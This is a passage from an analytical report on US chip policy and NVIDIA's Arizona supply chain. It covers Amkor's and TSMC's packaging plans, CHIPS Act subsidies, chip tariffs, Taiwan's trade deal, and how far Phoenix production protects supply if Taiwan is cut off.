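Amkor's announcement gives $1.5 billion as the figure for the agreement and does not state the amount, payment date or repayment period of the prepayment, though The Next Web treats the whole sum as prepaid. Neither company has said how much capacity NVIDIA gets. Even so, the agreement is stronger evidence of demand than Amkor usually has, since Amkor says in its annual report that customers generally do not commit to buying any significant amount. NVIDIA also takes on some of the risk, because it will wait longer for Amkor's services if the plant opens late.

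Amkor said in September that customer commitments had already exceeded the space in phase 1. It named no customers for phase 2. NVIDIA will therefore share a full plant with Apple until at least 2030.

### How much phase 1 could package

The best public figures for capacity are about 14,500 wafers and 3.7 million units a month, according to *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, a project summary from NIST, the federal agency that houses the CHIPS program. These figures describe the older plan, with $1.7 billion of capital spending and production from the end of 2027, so they are only a rough guide to what Amkor is now building.

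Investors expected TSMC to have capacity for 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Amkor's capacity of 14,500 would be 10% to 12% of that if all of it went to similar packages.

Amkor was almost certainly planning mostly for chips much smaller than Blackwell, and Apple's phone processors would fit that description. Dividing the units in the plan by the wafers gives about 255 units per wafer, but a carrier wafer holds only about 12 interposers of Blackwell's size. At 12 per wafer, Amkor could package at most 174,000 such GPUs a month, less than 5% of the planned units. Some units may go through assembly or testing without any wafer processing, which would distort the ratio, but the conclusion would still hold.

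Even if Amkor packaged no Apple chips, its older plan would cover only a third to three-quarters of the 20,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month that a Phoenix fab devoted to Blackwell would need. Phase 1 could handle a useful share of NVIDIA's Arizona production, but much of the rest would still go to Taiwan unless TSMC opened a packaging plant in Arizona too.

### Whether Amkor can do the work

Amkor has its own versions of TSMC's packaging methods. Engel compared one, S-Connect, to CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS with silicon bridges. Amkor also offers packages with a full silicon interposer, like the original CoWoS.

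Amkor could therefore package NVIDIA's chips in Peoria in two ways. TSMC could transfer its CoWoS process to Amkor and subcontract the work. NVIDIA could then keep its package design and would mainly need to qualify the plant. Or NVIDIA could buy S-Connect directly from Amkor, which would probably require a new package design. Engel said in April that more than five customers, at different levels of qualification, were working with Amkor on S-Connect and a related method without bridges.

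Most of this work is happening in South Korea. Amkor planned to use the same family of methods there for a new data-center CPU, with output starting to rise in the second quarter of 2026 and reaching high volume in the second half. Engel said the vast majority of the year's equipment spending was going into advanced packaging in Korea and related wafer work in Taiwan. In November Amkor broke ground on another building at its Gwangju campus to meet demand for AI packaging, according to Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026).

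The Korean lines help Arizona because Amkor can find the faults in a process in Korea before copying it to Peoria. But with those lines, NVIDIA could also use Amkor and still have its chips packaged in Asia. The July agreement covers both regions, although the prepayment is for American capacity.

### TSMC's own packaging plants

In March 2025, TSMC announced two advanced packaging plants for Arizona, part of an extra $100 billion of investment in the state. In January 2026, C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, told analysts that the company was applying for permits to build the first. Both plants were still being planned in June, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

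Amkor allowed a little over two years between breaking ground and starting production. If TSMC began construction in the second half of 2026 and worked at the same pace, its first Arizona packaging plant would open in late 2028 or early 2029. TSMC might be faster, since it already has a site, a workforce and suppliers in Phoenix, but its first fab there fell behind schedule.

Press reports in mid-2025 said the plants would use newer packaging methods than CoWoS. The first plant would use SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), in which TSMC bonds dies directly on top of one another. The second would use CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), which replaces the round carrier wafer with a rectangular panel, so less area is wasted at the edges when the packages are large. TSMC may have changed these plans since.

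If the reports were right, TSMC designed the plants for chips from 2028 onward. Stacking would suit NVIDIA's Feynman generation, but Blackwell doesn't need it. That would help explain the contract with Amkor, which can package chips in Arizona using established methods while TSMC builds plants for newer ones.

### SPIL and its parent

SPIL's American plant is the least certain part of NVIDIA's April 2025 announcement, which named SPIL as a partner. Later that month, Joseph Tung, the finance chief of SPIL's parent company, ASE, told analysts that ASE was still evaluating a customer's invitation to invest in the United States and had not decided how much to spend or when, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's ASE*.

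ASE's position had changed only a little by June 2026. CNA's *吳田玉：審慎評估美國布局 海外投資須符合經濟效益* (2026) reported that its chief operating officer, Tien Wu, said the American investment plan was continuing and ASE would evaluate it carefully. He said ASE would take projects abroad only after they had achieved results in Taiwan, so that both locations could be competitive. Asked about TSMC's contract with Amkor, he said he would be glad to see it succeed.

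The following month, *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) listed ASE and SPIL among the Taiwanese packaging companies speeding up their expansion outside Taiwan and China. This suggests more activity, though the expansion covered Southeast Asia as well as the United States. Even if ASE had committed that summer, a new plant built at Amkor's pace would not have opened before late 2028.

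SPIL has meanwhile expanded in Taiwan, where it opened a new plant in Taichung in January 2025 with Jensen Huang in attendance. Investors expected TSMC's packaging partners, including SPIL, to add about four times as much capacity by the end of 2026 as Amkor's older plan would provide in Arizona.

ASE's caution makes commercial sense. Its engineers, suppliers and largest customer are in Taiwan, and packaging is so scarce that it can fill new lines there immediately. An American plant would cost more and start later. NVIDIA dealt with the same problem at Amkor by paying in advance, and it may have to make ASE a similar offer.

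### Will Blackwell still be in production?

NVIDIA's public roadmap has Rubin arriving in 2026, an enlarged version called Rubin Ultra in 2027, and Feynman in 2028. Blackwell will therefore be at least one generation behind when Amkor's first line opens, and Feynman will be due the same year.

NVIDIA keeps making a design after the next one appears. It began shipping Hopper, Blackwell's predecessor, in volume in late 2022 and was still selling Hopper GPUs three years later. Blackwell reached customers in volume around the start of 2025, so it will be about three years old in early 2028. TSMC will also still have 4 nm lines to fill in Phoenix, and Blackwell is the NVIDIA data-center GPU those lines can make.

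A small run of American-packaged Blackwell GPUs is possible in 2028, but large volumes are unlikely. NVIDIA would have to qualify an ageing product at Amkor's new plant in Peoria, and Blackwell will be over four years old by 2029, when Amkor expects substantial output. Space in phase 1 is also scarce, and NVIDIA can earn more by using it for newer GPUs. Amkor's announcement of the July agreement refers to "next-generation" platforms and does not mention Blackwell.

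Rubin is a better candidate. TSMC aims to begin 3 nm production in Phoenix in the second half of 2027, so the first Rubin dies from Arizona could be ready about when Amkor's plant opens. NVIDIA has not announced that it will make Rubin there. If it does, and both plants keep to their schedules, the first NVIDIA data-center GPU with dies made and packaged in Arizona could appear in 2028.

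## What part did US policy play, and what has it gained?

TSMC chose Phoenix more than five years before NVIDIA's ceremony there and has since enlarged its plans for the site four times. Two presidents have supported the project with subsidies, and one has also threatened tariffs on chipmakers that build elsewhere. By December 2026 the United States had gained one working TSMC fab, with four more under construction or in preparation.

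### From one fab to a $265 billion plan

| Announced | What TSMC added | Total investment | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | one 5 nm fab | $12 billion | Trump |
| December 2022 | a 3 nm fab, and 4 nm instead of 5 nm in the first | $40 billion | Biden |
| April 2024 | a third fab, for 2 nm or beyond | over $65 billion | Biden |
| March 2025 | three fabs, two packaging plants and a research center | $165 billion | Trump |
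| July 2026 | at least four more plants, including packaging | $265 billion | Trump |

TSMC planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. It then made up most of the lost time and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. The second fab is further behind. TSMC first said it would start making 3 nm chips there in 2026, then in 2027 or 2028. In October 2026 it settled on the third quarter of 2027, according to a transcript on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

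| Fab | Process | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N4 | in volume production |
| 2 | N3 | building complete, TSMC installing equipment |
| 3 | N2 and A16 | under construction, equipment due from September 2027 |
| 4 | N2 and A16 | site preparation under way by July |
| 5 | more advanced nodes | ground broken by December |

The date for equipment in the third fab and the state of the fourth come from Chen.

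TSMC's $265 billion Arizona plan has no timetable. Wei, the company's chief executive, told analysts in July that the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. Even if it spent half that much in Arizona every year, the plan would take more than eight years. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, and in October Wei said it had sent a team to evaluate sites in Texas.

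### Who deserves the credit?

Huang credited President Trump's vision at the ceremony, and he was partly right, judging by the dates. Trump's first administration courted TSMC and was in office when the company announced the fab. But TSMC had the fab in volume production before Trump's second term began in January 2025, and NVIDIA was already discussing Blackwell production there in December 2024. His second-term policies therefore cannot explain why the fab could make Blackwell wafers.

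TSMC began building in Phoenix more than a year before President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. It had no guaranteed subsidy when it started, though it was already asking Washington to help cover the higher cost of building in America. TSMC would probably have built the first fab without the act. It is less certain that it would have built the second and third, since it announced both after the act had passed, and announced the third together with its preliminary subsidy deal.

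Trump has a better claim to credit for the later expansion. TSMC added $100 billion six weeks after he returned to office, while he was threatening tariffs on imported chips. But demand for AI chips was also growing very fast, and Wei attributed the next $100 billion to demand from American customers. Nobody outside TSMC can say how much of the increase came from the tariff threat.

Trump also continued part of Biden's policy. In March 2025 he called the CHIPS Act "horrible" and asked Congress to get rid of it. Four months later he signed a budget law that made the act's tax credit more generous.

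### Grants, loans and the tax credit

The CHIPS Act includes $39 billion of direct incentives for chip companies, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Applauds Amkor's $2 Billion Investment in Arizona Semiconductor Industry*. In November 2024, the Commerce Department finalized TSMC's share, a grant of up to $6.6 billion and loans of up to $5 billion. It pays the grant in instalments as TSMC reaches milestones, and TSMC received the first $1.5 billion by the end of that year. The full grant would cover about 10% of the $65 billion plan it was meant for, but only 2.5% of $265 billion.

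The loans matter less. If the government charged one percentage point less than private lenders, a $5 billion loan would save TSMC $50 million a year. TSMC held $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026.

The investment tax credit is by far the largest subsidy. The CHIPS Act set it at 25% of the cost of a chip factory's buildings and equipment, and the 2025 budget law raised it to 35% for buildings and equipment that enter service after 2025. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take it as a cash payment. A fab with $20 billion of qualifying costs would receive $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. Under the 2025 law, construction has to begin before 2027, which gives TSMC a reason to start early and may be why it broke ground on its fifth fab when it did.

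The credit makes each wafer cheaper to produce because a chipmaker spreads the cost of a fab over the wafers it makes there. If this depreciation is half the cost of a wafer, a 35% credit lowers the wafer's cost by about 17%.

### What it costs to make chips in Arizona

Estimates of the extra cost have fallen since 2022, when Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said that making chips in the United States cost 50% more than in Taiwan. He based that figure on an older TSMC plant in Washington State. In March 2025, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a firm that analyzes chips and their costs, estimated that processing a wafer cost less than 10% more in Phoenix than in Taiwan. That July, Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said her company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Phoenix.

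Su's range is the best evidence because she described what a customer pays. Hutcheson estimated TSMC's cost, which can differ from its price. It is unclear how much either figure reflects the subsidies.

In 2023 Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said construction costs for a fab were four to five times as high in the United States as in Taiwan. But most of the money spent on a fab goes on machines, which cost about the same everywhere and need few workers to run them.

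The cost difference is tiny for NVIDIA. If a 4 nm wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and 20% more in Phoenix, the extra $4,000 adds between $150 and $290 to the cost of each GPU, since a wafer might yield 14 to 26 of them. Each GPU accounts for about $55,000 of Huang's $4 million price for a rack of 72.

The cost is more noticeable for TSMC, but the company can afford it. TSMC expects its new foreign fabs, including those in Japan and Germany, to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Two to three points is about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion on its second-quarter 2026 revenue of $40.2 billion. Yet its gross margin that quarter was 67.7%, up from the 59.5% reported on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), held the day before the wafer ceremony.

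### The chip tariff that hardly touches AI servers

Trump's tariffs on chips are based on Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of chips in April 2025, the same month NVIDIA announced its American supply chain. The resulting 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them took effect on 15 January 2026. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

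The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, and most consumer and industrial uses. The commerce secretary can also exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, this leaves the tariff covering a narrow set of imports not intended for use in the United States.

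These were mainly chips on their way to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a GPU from the Hopper generation, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The government collects that share through the tariff when the chips pass through the United States. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out.

The tariff's technical limits support the same conclusion. As issued, they cover two narrow bands of performance and memory bandwidth. The band with 4.5 to 5 terabytes per second of bandwidth fits the H200, and the one with 5.8 to 6.2 fits AMD's MI325X. Data-center Blackwell has about 8 terabytes per second, which is above both.

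In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of goods in the customs category that includes servers, almost free of the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes this to the data-center exemption. That may overstate the exemption's importance, because the tariff would not have applied to Blackwell servers even without it.

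The exemption would matter more if Trump widened the tariff. The proclamation required the commerce secretary to update him on data-center chips by 1 July 2026, but did not require the update to be published. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) notes that no report was public by late August. It also cites a technology trade association's estimate that a 25% tariff on data centers would cost the economy $90 billion a year. The association's members would pay much of it, so they have an interest in a high number. The estimate is still plausible, because a 25% duty on imports at their early 2026 level would come to about $72 billion a year before any wider effects.

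The proclamation also set out a second phase, with a broader tariff at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production. In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariff and others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). By 26 November the administration had not announced the rate.

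### The deal with Taiwan

Taiwan negotiated its terms for that broader tariff in advance. Under a January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, a company that builds chip capacity in America can import some chips free of Section 232 duty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* gives the duty-free quota as 2.5 times the planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times the new capacity afterwards.

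Suppose TSMC builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month. It could import the output of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction but only 30,000 afterward, so a company has to keep building to retain the larger allowance.

Taiwan says it has secured a tariff rate of 15% or less on imports above the quota, according to 謝's *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低* (2026). In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, was still negotiating the quota and a list of exempt goods. She hoped the tariff would come late, "the later the better", 中央社 reported in *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

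The table shows what applied in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| TSMC's grant | final; paid in instalments |
| Investment tax credit | 35%, for projects begun before 2027 |
| 25% tariff on certain AI chips | in force, with wide exemptions |
| Broader chip tariff | not announced |
| Taiwan's duty-free quota | agreed, but without effect until the broader tariff exists |
| Section 301 duty on some Taiwanese goods | 10%, with a 15% duty proposed |

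Section 301 is a separate law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. The administration turned to it after the Supreme Court struck down its emergency tariffs in February. The 10% duty began in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). The proposed 15% duty would exempt semiconductors, computers and servers, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. The United States plans a hearing in January 2027.

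A tariff on a raw material could still affect chipmakers. In August Trump ordered a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers, to start on 4 December (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*). Taiwan initially pointed to exemptions for chip companies that invest in the United States, but it was still negotiating over them in late November, according to 謝.

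### How customs would treat a Phoenix die

If TSMC packages a Phoenix-made Blackwell die in Taiwan and the die returns inside a finished GPU or server, US customs would probably treat the GPU as Taiwanese, though there appears to be no published ruling on a CoWoS package. Customs assigns a product to the last country where it became a new article with a different name, character or use, and it has generally counted chip packaging as such a change. After 2018, for example, importers paid the tariffs on Chinese goods for American dies packaged in China.

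The GPU's importer should owe nothing under the 25% tariff. The tariff applies to covered products from any country, so the customs category matters more than the GPU's origin. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* lists codes for computers, their units and their parts. A server falls under these codes, but customs usually classifies a bare packaged chip under a different one. In either case, Blackwell's memory bandwidth is outside the tariff's limits, and a GPU for an American data center would be exempt anyway.

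If Trump extended the tariff to Blackwell and ended the exemption, the duty on a $4 million rack would be $1 million. It is unclear whether the importer could deduct the value of the American dies. The proclamation has no rule for dies packaged abroad. An older provision allows a deduction for American components assembled abroad, but only if they left the country ready for assembly. Phoenix wafers probably leave uncut, so their dies may not qualify. Customs would also have to decide whether the provision applies to this tariff.

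The deduction would save little. At $24,000 for a Phoenix wafer, the dies for 72 GPUs cost about $66,000 to $123,000, so deducting that cost would lower the duty by $17,000 to $31,000. TSMC's quota could be worth far more if it covered servers that other companies import, but it is unclear from the published terms whether it does.

### Would Phoenix help in a war over Taiwan?

The security argument for the fab is that China might blockade or attack Taiwan, which by common estimates makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. According to the proclamation, the United States fully manufactures about 10% of its chips. A fab in Phoenix would be out of reach of a blockade.

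In December 2026, making wafers in Arizona still did little to protect the supply of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, because they depended on packaging in Taiwan. The supply of processors that need no interposer was better protected, since packaging companies in South Korea and Malaysia could have handled many of them.

Amkor's plant should make NVIDIA's GPUs less dependent on Taiwan from 2028, though only on a small scale at first. Even then, TSMC's Phoenix site would depend on the company's engineers in Taiwan, who develop its new processes. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a node like A14 and bring it to high-volume production. If the Phoenix site were cut off from Taiwan, it could keep using its existing processes but could not easily move to the next one.

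TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona once it had completed its $165 billion plan. The rest would be mainly in Taiwan. US policy has so far provided partial protection against the loss of Taiwan, and that protection will be greater in the 2030s than it is today.

### Taiwan's worries and its limits on TSMC

Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a "silicon shield". They argue that China would hesitate to destroy factories it depends on, and that the United States has more reason to defend Taiwan because it needs the island's chips. Moving production abroad might weaken that protection. After TSMC's announcement in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company as a protection fee.

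Taiwan's government replies that TSMC follows its customers and that investment abroad strengthens Taiwan's position. When TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026, the government repeated this and promised to help the company keep expanding at home, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. It has also refused some American requests. In 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs from Taiwan, and Cheng said Taiwan had not agreed to such a split and would not.

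The shield is unlikely to disappear soon. Taiwan has 13 plants under way and will keep most of the newest capacity, so the United States will depend on the island well into the 2030s. In deciding whether to attack, China may also consider other things, such as its own military strength and whether the United States would fight.

Taiwan can also limit which technology TSMC exports. Officials said in late 2025 that foreign fabs must stay at least two generations behind, a policy known as N-2, and a 2025 law strengthened the government's power to block investments abroad. The policy's strictness depends on whether officials count processes still in development. TSMC's full generations run from 5 nm (which includes N4) through 3 nm and 2 nm to A14, due in Taiwan in 2028. When TSMC's second Arizona fab begins making 3 nm chips in 2027, it will be one generation behind the newest process in production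 in Taiwan, but two behind A14, which is still in development. If officials count only processes in production, TSMC will need an exception for that fab.
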